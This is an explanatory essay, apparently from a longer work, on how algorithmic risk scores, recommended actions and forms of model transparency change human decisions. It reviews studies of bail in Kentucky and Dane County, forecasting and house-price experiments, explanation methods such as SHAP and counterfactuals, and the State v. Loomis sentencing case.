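This estimate may be slightly too high, because some judges may not have heard the risk levels until the law required officers to mention them. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommended action does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. The 6.2 points therefore include about one-fifth of the effect of changing the label from "high" to "moderate". That effect can't exceed 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.8),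 so the recommended action alone accounts for at least 4.6 points. Albright puts the increase for these marginal cases at 30–40%.

Earlier accounts give a higher figure. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) reports a 50% increase for defendants just below the cut-off. In the latest version of the study, 50% is the unadjusted increase for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

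Albright also examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without hearing a label, yet release without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%. New information about risk can hardly explain that increase.

The law had a much smaller effect on how many people left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Many defendants pay money bail and go home, so dropping the payment does not always free someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail. Judges also still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

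### Who takes the blame

Albright attributes the change to the blame judges expect for their mistakes. As in Virginia, a judge faces more criticism for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone needlessly. When the legislature recommends release, the judge can share that blame with the legislators.

Judges changed their decisions when they were given a recommended action, even though they already knew the risk level. The recommendation therefore mattered as more than information about risk, which fits the explanation based on blame. Albright also offers anecdotal evidence that New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In another of Albright's anecdotes, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal over a low bail that was inconsistent with the risk assessment of a defendant who went on to kill.

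However, nobody measured blame in Kentucky, and other explanations fit the same figures. Judges may have felt obliged to follow a policy set by the legislature, whatever the consequences for themselves. Having to give even a short reason may have discouraged some from overruling the recommendation. Officers gave judges a label instead of a probability, so judges may also have inferred from the law that "moderate" meant safer than they had thought. This last explanation doesn't fit well for people with no points, whom judges already knew to be low-risk. The study is strong evidence that the recommended action changed decisions, but much weaker evidence about why.

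### When disagreeing has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, examine what happens if decision-makers face a greater penalty for mistakes when they go against the algorithm's recommendation. The extra penalty could come from an audit or public criticism. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure losses relative to the recommended action.

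In their model, a judge releases a defendant when the risk, given everything the judge knows, is below a cut-off. Let c be the cost of a needless detention, k the cost of a crime on release, and d the judge's extra personal cost for a mistake made against the recommendation. The cut-offs are:

- no recommended action: c / (c + k)
- the algorithm recommends jail: c / (c + k + d)
- the algorithm recommends release: (c + d) / (c + k + d)

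(McLaughlin and Spiess allow d to differ between the two kinds of mistake.) With the earlier costs of 10 and 30, and an extra cost of 10, the cut-offs are 25%, 20% and 40%. The table shows what this does to two defendants, one with a 22% risk of a new crime and one with a 35% risk:

| Defendant and recommended action | Judge's expected cost of release | Judge's expected cost of jail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
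| 22% risk, none | 0.22 × 30 = 6.6 | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | Release |
| 22% risk, jail | 0.22 × 40 = 8.8 | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | Jail |
| 35% risk, none | 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 | Jail |
| 35% risk, release | 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 | 0.65 × 20 = 13.0 | Release |

In each pair of rows, the judge believes the same thing about the defendant but makes a different decision. The judge also uses private information less. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge learns about a hospital stay that lowers the defendant's risk from 30% to 22%. That is low enough to justify release at a cut-off of 25%, but the judge will now jail him anyway.

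McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people follow recommendations too closely when rejecting one has a downside for them. A designer can reduce the harm by recommending an action less often if people are reluctant to reject it, or by recommending nothing when the algorithm is unsure.

Their conclusion depends on the judge and the designer agreeing about c and k. Kentucky's legislators evidently thought that judges required money too often. Suppose society gives a crime committed on release a weight of 30, but a judge who fears the headlines gives it 50. The judge's cut-off is then 10 / 60, or about 17%, instead of 25%. If a recommendation to release removes 20 points of blame, the judge's cut-off rises to the 25% that society wants. Removing 40 points would raise it to 50%, which is too lenient. Whether protection from blame improves decisions therefore depends on how far the judge's incentives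 were from the public's and on how much protection the recommendation gives.

Other evidence suggests that recommended actions strongly influence decisions. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that when officials miscalculated a guideline sentence, the error affected the sentences judges imposed. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so his study can't separate the two effects.

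### Unequal effects at equal scores

Kentucky's statewide recommendation made judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score less alike, although it might be expected to do the opposite, according to Albright (2024), an earlier version of the same study. Before the law, judges released low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way. The law increased the chance of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with exactly the same number of points on the risk assessment.

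Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Black people make up less than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30% in a few. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for each additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their cases.

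Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection, but the evidence for this is thin. Differences in judges' experience, elections and local crime rates did not explain the pattern. The link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so rural judges may just have responded more. The main text of the 2025 version omits the analysis by race, so these estimates don't reflect the paper's later revisions.

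A court can't predict from risk scores alone how a recommended action will affect racial gaps. If judges had followed Kentucky's recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

### A risk score can change what people value

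Even without a recommended action, a risk score may affect more than people's predictions. Because it describes the chance of a crime, it may draw their attention to crime and away from other concerns, such as the harm that jail does to someone who has not been convicted.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. Participants made simulated decisions about jailing defendants before trial or about government loans for home improvements. A bail decision has to balance protecting the public against the defendant's liberty, and a loan programme has to balance limiting defaults against helping people on low incomes.

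In Green and Chen's account, a person making such a decision first estimates the risk, then decides what to do about it, given everything else that matters. A score that raises someone's estimate from 20% to 40% may lead them to choose jail even if their values haven't changed. To detect a change in values, researchers have to compare decisions made at the same perceived risk, with and without the score. The experiment by Skeem and colleagues with 340 judges could not settle whether the score changed the judges' values, because it compared only their decisions.

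In an invented example, people without a score jail 30% of the defendants whose risk they put at 20%, and 60% of those whose risk they put at 60%. With a score, they jail 25% and 70% of the same two groups. They perceive the same risk in both situations, but give it more weight in the decision when they have a score.

In the bail experiment, the score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. Black defendants have higher measured risk on average, so giving more weight to risk widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan experiment, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In both experiments, the change in how participants weighed risk worked against the benefits of more accurate predictions.

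The disparity in detention grew only slightly, and the participants were lay people whose decisions had no consequences. The analysis also depends on measuring perceived risk accurately, because an error could be mistaken for a change in values. Green and Chen argue that the result may still apply to professionals, because in other experiments judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people.

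Fear of blame can't easily explain these results, because the participants didn't answer to voters or superiors. The results also run in the opposite direction from those in Kentucky, where judges already had risk levels and became more lenient when the legislature told them what to do with those levels. A court that shows a score without recommending an action therefore leaves the value judgement to the judge, but may still influence it. A recommended action might counteract that influence by showing how much risk the court is willing to accept, although Green and Chen did not test this.

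### The Dane County trial

Albright had to reconstruct the effect of a recommended action from a change in the law. In the randomised trial in Dane County, seeing the PSA scores and the recommended action raised the judge's agreement with that action by 5.6 percentage points. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published show how the rise differed by action:

| Recommended action | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
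|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

Recommendations of cash bail raised its use by about 8 percentage points. Recommendations of a signature bond raised the use of signature bonds by about 3 points, though that change could be due to chance. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the PSA affected which defendants got cash bail but had little effect on how many did. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

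The judge's error rate was the same with and without the PSA, so the changed decisions corrected about as many mistakes as they created.

The judge's decisions would probably have been worse if the judge had agreed with the formula more often. The trial had no hearings at which the formula decided alone, and some outcomes are unobserved because of the selective labels problem, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range that must contain the difference between the formula's error rate and the judge's. The formula made significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed hearings and new violent arrests, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. It recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

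The PSA may still predict well despite this result. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A formula that accepts less risk will produce more needless cash bail even if its forecasts are good. The same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have done better, so a court that gets a disappointing result should examine both the scores and the table that turns them into actions.

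In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions outside Dane County in which judges had overruled an algorithm. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and that most judges' departures from it were no better than random. A recommended action that discourages departures would do little harm there and could do some good, but in Dane County it would discourage a judge who was often right to disagree.

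### Why Kentucky and Dane County differ

Recommended actions seem to have changed many decisions in Kentucky and few in Dane County, but the two studies did not test the same thing:

| | Kentucky | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| What judges had without the recommended action | Usually the risk level | No score |
| What the study added | A recommended action, and the risk level where judges had not used it | Three scores and a recommended action |
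| Cases with a lenient recommendation | 90% | 64% |
| Lenient decisions without the recommendation | 32% | 75% |
| Main result | 15 points more leniency in low-risk and moderate-risk cases | No change in the overall use of cash bail |

Much of the difference comes from how far each recommendation was from existing practice. Kentucky's judges had required money bail or detention in 69% of the cases where the law began to recommend against it, so a 15-point rise in leniency means that about 22% of those decisions changed. The Dane County judge imposed cash bail in only 15% of the cases where the formula recommended a signature bond, so a rise of about 3 points is equivalent to 23% of those cash bail decisions. The Dane County figure is too imprecise to show that the two responses were equal, but it isn't evidence that the judge there was less responsive to lenient recommendations. Near Kentucky's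 cut-off, where judges had been harshest, the recommended action changed only 5% to 8% of the decisions that could have changed.

Also, Kentucky's recommendations could only make judges more lenient, so their effects added up across the state, whereas Dane County's pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it.

Protection from blame may have been stronger in Kentucky, where the recommendation came from a state law that judges could cite in public. In Dane County, it came from a local formula and was given only in some cases. The hearings also differed. Kentucky's judges heard about a defendant from an officer on the phone, without the defendant present and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges. A judge who holds a hearing in court may have more private information, and so more reason to disagree with the recommendation. Neither study tested these explanations.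 Kentucky's figures also cover hundreds of judges, while Dane County's come from a single county.

The findings on decision quality don't conflict, because Albright did not measure whether Kentucky's decisions became more accurate. The recommendation achieved the legislature's aim of reducing money bail. Judging it by its effect on crime would require knowing what the additional defendants did after their release. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure the change in mistakes but couldn't tell whether the scores or the recommended action caused it, because the judge always received them together. Separating the two effects would require a trial with a third set of hearings, in which the judge sees the scores without a recommended action.

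## What the model uses and how it was built

In Dane County, the judge often had good reason to disagree with the formula. To disagree well, a judge has to work out what the formula has missed, and a description of the model might help. Such a description can cover three different things:

| Description | Bail example | How a judge might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts the model uses | The PSA counts missed court dates but not the reasons for them | Adjust for a fact that the model lacks |
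| What data it learned from | The PSA's developers worked from about 750,000 cases | Trust it less for a defendant unlike the people in those cases |
| Why it gave this recommendation | Two of this man's four points come from last year's missed court date | Check whether that reason holds up |

A court can have one of the three without the others, though people often call them all "transparency". For example, the maker of COMPAS keeps the calculation secret, but judges can find out what the questionnaire covers.

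### The same weight in every case

People who know something that an algorithm doesn't may still use that knowledge badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to combine an algorithm's prediction with their own by a simple rule:

final answer = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w stays the same in every case, whether or not the person has useful private information.

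Suppose a shop manager has to forecast the sales of two products, and the algorithm predicts 100 for each. The manager knows that a promotion the algorithm doesn't take into account will add 40 sales of product A. The manager has no extra information about product B.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's reading of the facts that both have | 90 | 90 |
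| Value of private information | +40 | 0 |
| Manager's own estimate | 130 | 90 |
| Final answer with w = 0.5 | 115 | 95 |
| Right answer | 140 | 100 |

By splitting the difference, the manager leaves out half of the 40 extra sales and keeps half of the 10-unit mistake in reading the shared facts. The result is too close to the algorithm's number for product A and too far from it for product B.

Choosing a better weight doesn't solve the problem. The right answer for product A is 140, and no weighted average of the two estimates, 100 and 130, can reach it. To get both products right, the manager would have to give the algorithm a weight of −1/3 for A and 1 for B. With a single weight between 0 and 1 for both products, the lowest possible average error is 10 units, which the manager reaches only by ignoring the algorithm.

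A different rule works much better here:

final answer = algorithm's prediction + value of private information

This gives 140 and 100. It assumes that the algorithm accounts for the shared facts correctly, but it doesn't require a perfect estimate of the promotion. A manager who thought the promotion was worth only 25 sales would answer 125 and 100, an average error of 7.5.

The example also shows a weakness in weight of advice as a measure of reliance. A manager who sees the prediction of 100 and moves from 130 to 140 has a weight of −1/3, which looks like a perverse reaction to the advice even though 140 is exactly right.

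### Telling people which facts the algorithm uses

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their idea in three online experiments. In the first, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and the researchers estimate that this raised participants' prediction error by 20–61%.

The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling participants which facts the algorithm used. This cut their error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how the algorithm used those facts. They also became better at judging how to adjust each prediction.

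This result makes sense because the manager in the example can safely add 40 sales only if the algorithm hasn't already counted the promotion. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows the person has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the model, however accurate it usually is. But if the model's inputs already included the broken leg, adjusting the prediction for it would count it twice.

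In the third experiment, the researchers tried to move participants away from averaging altogether. They encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, as in the addition rule above. This cut error by 34%. The 34% and the 25% come from different experiments, so the nine-point difference doesn't measure how much the extra step added.

Feddersen reviews company records that fit this account. At a British healthcare company, managers' large changes to statistical forecasts improved accuracy more often than their small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large reductions improved forecasts, but increases, especially small ones, made them worse on average. A manager who knows about a cancelled order has a reason to make a large change, while one with no such information may still adjust the forecast slightly.

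A constant weight isn't always a mistake, though. In a study of five companies by Blattberg and Hoch, which Feddersen also describes, managers and statistical models were about equally accurate, and combining their forecasts improved accuracy. Averaging is sensible when people can't tell which of their estimates contain useful private information, because some of the errors cancel. If they could have told the cases apart, averaging makes the result less accurate than it could have been.

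Judges may find the addition rule harder to apply than managers do. A manager can look up how many sales the last promotion added, but a judge has no comparable record of how much a hospital stay should lower a defendant's risk.

### Reflecting on facts that the model cannot see

Feature transparency seems well suited to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers hear the call but the model uses only administrative records. But *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that the workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. In interviews, they were unsure what information it used, and some knew better than others that it couldn't use what was said on the call.

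These interviews prompted Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues to test reminders about information that isn't available to a model (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). They ran the experiment on house prices instead of child welfare because online participants were more likely to know something about houses.

The 664 participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. They saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that used only five of them. The researchers had withheld the rating of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating from the model. They chose the houses so that accounting for these facts should raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, which meant that participants could not do well just by adding to the prediction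 every time.

For the first 12 houses, participants learned the actual price after each answer. They got no feedback on the last 12, which the researchers used to measure the results. One group received no information about the missing facts. A second received a notice at the start that named them. A third received the same notice and a reminder beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted.

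The repeated reminders changed how people used the model, particularly the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. In the other two groups, these experienced participants relied less on the model and more on their own judgment of all the facts, including some that the model had already used. With reminders, their answers came much closer to a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing facts. One participant described assuming that the model treated the missing facts as average, then adjusting the price up or down from there. The reminders had led people to this method, the addition rule, although they had not been told to use it.

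It did not clearly make them more accurate. All three groups beat the model, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance:

| Information about the missing facts | How much closer to the sale price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice and repeated reminders | $20,226 |

The notice at the start may even have done harm. Among less experienced participants, it slightly increased prediction error and raised price estimates overall, although the missing facts should have lowered the price of half of the houses. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice reduced people's trust in the model without helping them use it better, and that repeated reminders about specific facts limited this distrust. However, the increase in error was barely significant and came from one of six comparisons, so it could easily be due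 to chance.

Participants may have gained so little because they didn't need the help. Even without a notice, they learned to take the bathrooms and the rating of materials into account. They had only eight facts to look through, and they saw the true price of 12 houses. A hotline worker has hundreds of items to consider and rarely gets prompt feedback, so reminders might be more useful in that job. Holstein and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for future work.

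The type of heating shows why a list of missing facts can mislead. Heating predicts house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the model's other inputs already carried most of the same information. Someone who learns that the model ignores heating might adjust for it and count that information twice. Inexperienced participants who received a notice started to factor in the type of heating during the first 12 houses, then stopped once they had seen enough prices. Without this feedback, they might have continued.

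### Showing the model's workings

A court can show the whole calculation, not just a list of inputs, as the PSA's published point tables do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total, to test whether this helps.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the formula, including the number by which the model multiplied each fact, while the other half saw the model as a black box. A further group had no model. Both models gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

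Participants who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other participants did. Following it would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overvalued them. Participants who could see the model's formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country.

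The fourth experiment tested whether the formula had distracted participants. Some participants saw extra text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of a visible formula essentially disappeared for them. The researchers later reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that participants who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at predicting prices. They had not planned this analysis, but it also points to information overload.

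A judge who uses the same point table every week would probably be less distracted by it than people who had practised on ten apartments. The experiments can't show how much of the problem would remain after months of use.

In Feddersen's own experiment, some transparency did help. Online workers adjusted sales forecasts for the American retailer Walmart, using one of three screens. The first showed only the forecast. The second also split it into a general trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of special events, and people who used it made fewer harmful adjustments. The third let people change each part separately, and their adjustments varied widely and were the most harmful overall. Users were most satisfied with the first screen, so asking people which design they like is a poor way to choose one.

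People may be more willing to leave a prediction unchanged when they can see the method behind it. This could explain both Feddersen's result and the apartment experiments, because it would prevent needless changes to good forecasts and necessary changes to bad ones. But we would then expect people in the apartment experiments to have followed the visible models more closely on ordinary apartments, and they didn't.

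A newer experiment looked at an earlier step, the decision to use a model at all. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Their model adds up a separate effect for each fact:

prediction = constant + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

Some participants saw a graph of each effect. Before making 20 predictions, 180 of the participants had to decide whether to use the model for all 20. Seeing the graphs made a small, statistically insignificant difference to this choice. With 97 people who saw the graphs and 83 who didn't, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

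Letting people change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes made them significantly more likely to choose it. Having some control over the result seems to have mattered more to them than an explanation of the method. But choosing a model more often doesn't show that people can recognise its mistakes.

### Training data and unusual cases

A model may also fail because a case is unlike those it was trained on. A risk tool built on city defendants may misjudge people in a rural county, where missing a bus is a more common reason for missing court. In child welfare, the training data also contain little about the calls that workers dismissed, an example of the selective labels problem.

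A description of the training data is harder to act on than a list of inputs. The hospital stay gives the judge a reason to lower the estimate of risk. Learning that the developers used city data gives the judge a reason to doubt the score, but doesn't indicate whether it is too high or too low. A judge who responds by trusting the tool a little less for everyone gives the score less weight, but still the same weight in every case.

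The information becomes more useful when someone applies it to the case at hand. The text about unusual apartments came close to this by drawing attention to the cases in which the model was likely to fail. Holstein and colleagues also point to experiments that showed promise in warning people when a particular case might differ from the training data. A court could do the same by noting beside the score that few defendants in the data had a record like this one. The judge would still have to work out whether the score was too high or too low.

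### Explaining a single recommendation

Many models are too complicated to explain with a formula or a set of graphs, so researchers have developed ways to explain one prediction at a time. Two common methods give different information about a prediction.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the facts that produced it. Suppose a model's average prediction of re-arrest is 40%, and it gives a young man with several convictions 75%. His age alone would raise the prediction to 50%, and his convictions alone would raise it to 55%. The effect of each fact therefore depends on which one enters the calculation first:

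| | Added by his age | Added by his convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points | 25 points |
| Convictions first | 20 points | 15 points |
| Average | 15 points | 20 points |

The SHAP values are these averages, and they add up to the 35-point difference between 40% and 75%. When there are more facts, SHAP averages over all possible orders or approximates that average.

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the case that would have produced a different prediction. For the same man, one might be "with one conviction instead of four, the model would have classified him as low-risk". The software library DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) generates several of these for each case.

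Both methods describe the model's behaviour, and neither can show that its prediction is right. The man's convictions may account for 20 points of the prediction even if the model gives convictions far too much weight.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested both methods with 559 online participants. Each participant rated 30 defendants from the Broward County data on their risk of committing a new crime, from 0 to 10. The researchers trained their own model on six facts from each defendant's profile. Participants saw those six facts plus the defendant's race and sex, which the model did not use. A tutorial explained which parts of the profile the model used, so every group had feature transparency.

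One group saw only the profiles and another saw the model's score as well. The remaining four groups also saw an explanation: a full or shortened list of the facts that SHAP had picked out, or three counterfactuals in which either any of the six facts or only three of them could change. The researchers calculated accuracy from the squared error, so that a perfect forecaster would score 1. The model scored 0.80, and people without it scored about 0.71. The table shows how much of that gap each kind of help closed:

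| What participants saw beside the profile | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and full SHAP lists | 54% |
| Score and the strongest SHAP fact in each direction | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals, any fact changed | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals, only three facts changed | 38% |

The score helped, but none of the explanations significantly improved on it. Participants still rated most of the explanations at least moderately useful, and those who found them more useful were no more accurate.

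When the score was wrong, participants who saw counterfactuals that could change any fact were more accurate than those who saw the score without an explanation. They were also the only group whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. But their overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of the group who saw only the score, which implies that they did worse when the score was right. The counterfactuals may simply have made them more sceptical, like the warning in the invented example at the start, which reduced the acceptance of good and bad advice alike.

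The explanations also did not stop people from adjusting for race. Participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, by 0.15 points when they saw the score alone and by as much as 0.59 with counterfactuals. One participant lowered the scores for Black defendants because they believed an algorithm written by humans was bound to contain some racism. An explanation of one score does little to confirm or refute that belief about how the model was built.

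With the shortened explanations, a reader also has to consider why the software picked the one or two facts it shows. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this problem in a theoretical model of software that highlights a few facts about a case instead of giving a prediction. In their model, a "sophisticated" reader takes the selection rule into account, while a "naive" reader treats the highlighted facts as if they had turned up by chance.

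Suppose, for example, that a file contains ten independent facts, and each is worrying for 30% of defendants who miss their hearing and 20% of those who attend. A worrying fact that a judge comes across by chance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 20% risk of missing the hearing to 27%. If software instead searches the file and highlights a worrying fact whenever there is one, it will find one for 97% of defendants who miss their hearing and 89% of those who attend. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.09, which raises the risk to 21%, but a naive judge who treats the highlighted fact as a chance find would still estimate 27%.

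### Why inputs can help more than reasons

In the shop example, the algorithm predicted better than the manager from the facts they both had, and the manager's only advantage was knowing about the promotion. A list of the algorithm's inputs draws the manager's attention to that advantage, whereas an explanation of the prediction draws it back to the shared facts and can lead the manager to judge them again. Some of the pretrial participants did this when they disagreed with the weight that the counterfactuals seemed to give to age.

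This account predicts that feature transparency will help only people who have useful information that the model lacks. The pretrial experiment fits. Everyone in it knew the model's inputs, but the only extra facts they had were race and sex, and even with the score they remained less accurate than the model. The bike experiment also gave participants no facts that the model lacked. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-fact model had six extra facts, but these added almost no predictive value, since the eight-fact model was hardly more accurate. These experiments therefore show that explanations didn't help people who had little to add. They are weaker evidence about people who may have more to add, such as a judge who has just heard from the defence lawyer.

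The house-price experiment is a harder test, because reminders produced no clear gain even though two of the missing facts were valuable. Feedback may explain this, since participants in every group had already learned to use those facts. The estimate was also imprecise, and accuracy was highest in the group with repeated reminders. Still, the result is a reason for caution about expecting reminders to cut error by as much as the 25% in the demand experiment.

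The radiologists are the strongest counterexample, because they knew that the AI used only the X-ray and still counted its evidence twice. They also looked at the X-ray, and a radiologist can't easily divide an overall impression of an image into what the AI used and what it didn't. A promotion or a hospital stay, by contrast, is a separate fact that a person can leave out or add. Feature transparency should therefore work better when private information comes as separate items, but no experiment described here has compared the two situations directly.

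Telling people which inputs a model uses isn't always necessary. The Allegheny workers compensated for many scores that were wrongly low, and they could see that a family was in trouble without knowing the model's inputs.

Reasons are also useful because a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one added to the score. A judge who learns of the hospital stay, for example, needs the point table to see how much the missed court date added. An explanation can also expose an error. If it lists three missed court dates and the defence lawyer knows of only one, someone can check the record.

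A decision-maker can see from a list of inputs which facts the model lacks, but not whether other inputs already serve as proxies for them, as the heating example showed. A court can check this against past cases only if its records include the missing fact, and a model often lacks a fact because nobody records it, as with a caller's tone of voice or a defendant's manner at the hearing. The decision-maker then has to judge from experience how much such a fact adds to the score.

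## Written warnings, accuracy figures and instructions

A judge can receive advice on how far to trust a model even if the judge can't find out how it weighs its inputs. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS scores at sentencing, although the calculation is secret, provided the scores came with written warnings. Researchers have since tested whether those warnings change decisions.

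### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Loomis* (2016), of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed charges when sentencing him, up to a maximum of 17 and a half years.

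Before the hearing, the judge received a presentence report, which describes an offender's background. It included COMPAS bar charts that showed a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. It also contained an instruction not to use risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone.

The prosecutor argued that the high scores should count towards the sentence, despite having a written warning against roughly this use of them. The judge had the same warning but cited the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017).

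Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check its accuracy because the method was secret, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness added that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which had only reinforced the other evidence.

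The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. But judges may not use the scores to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long, or treat a score as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

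Some of these instructions are hard to follow together. A low score that helps keep an offender out of prison is helping to decide whether to incarcerate him. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An experiment could hardly tell the two apart, because it would count any change in sentences caused by considering scores as reliance.

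The trial judge's explanation also raises the problem of double counting. The judge had already counted Loomis's criminal history and his failures under supervision. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history too, and the report listed answers such as 12 earlier arrests and 4 new charges or arrests while on probation. A high score therefore partly reflected evidence the judge had already counted. Treating the score as reinforcement risks signal dependence neglect, the same error that the radiologists showed. The ruling does not address this risk, and none of the required warnings mentions it.

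### What each warning asks of a judge

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list the limits on its use and should give five cautions. The court expected them to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. The table shows what a judge would have to do differently for each one to have that effect:

| Caution | Change needed in the judge's reasoning |
|---|---|
| The company has refused to reveal how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores | Give the score less weight, because nobody in court can check it |
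| The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals | Treat the score as a rate for similar people and look for facts that set this defendant apart |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk | Lower the estimated risk for minority defendants, by an unknown amount |
| COMPAS uses a national comparison group, nobody has finished testing it on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating | Correct for local differences, without knowing whether the score is too high or too low |
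| The tool's purpose was to help the Department of Corrections with treatment, supervision and parole | Use the score for conditions of supervision but leave it out of the choice of sentence |

Only the caution about minority offenders implies that the score may be wrong in a particular direction, but a judge still needs to know the size of the error. The racial gap in error rates in the Broward data is large, but it doesn't show how many points to take off one defendant's score. Lowering the estimate for every black defendant would also lower it for those who go on to reoffend.

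The caution about group data applies to every forecast, including the judge's own. A judge who expects a man to reoffend because similar men have done so is also relying on group data. The caution is a good reason to look for private information, such as the hospital stay, but it does not justify preferring the judge's estimate to the score.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicted that the warnings would fail. The warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, so judges can't tell how much to discount a score and might discount it too much. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate such a tool. Official endorsements encourage them to use it, and a score can anchor their judgment even when they doubt it.

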